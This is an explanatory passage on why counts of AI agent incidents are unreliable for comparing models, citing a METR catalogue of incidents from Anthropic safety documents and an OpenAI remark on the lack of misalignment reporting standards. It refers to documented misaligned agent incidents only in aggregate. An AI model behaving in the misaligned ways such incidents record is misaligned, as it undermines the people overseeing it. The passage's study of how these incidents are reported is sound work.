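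Incident counts are not a reliable way to tell how failures change with model size. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organization that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published safety documents: 13 involving Claude Mythos Preview, 7 involving Opus 4.7 and 1 involving Opus 4.6. These numbers could reflect how the models behave, but also how much Anthropic used each one, how closely it looked for incidents and how much it chose to publish. METR notes that public accounts often contain too little detail to interpret easily. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that AI developers still have no clear standard for reporting misalignment, so a company that reports more incidents than its rivals may only be more open about them.
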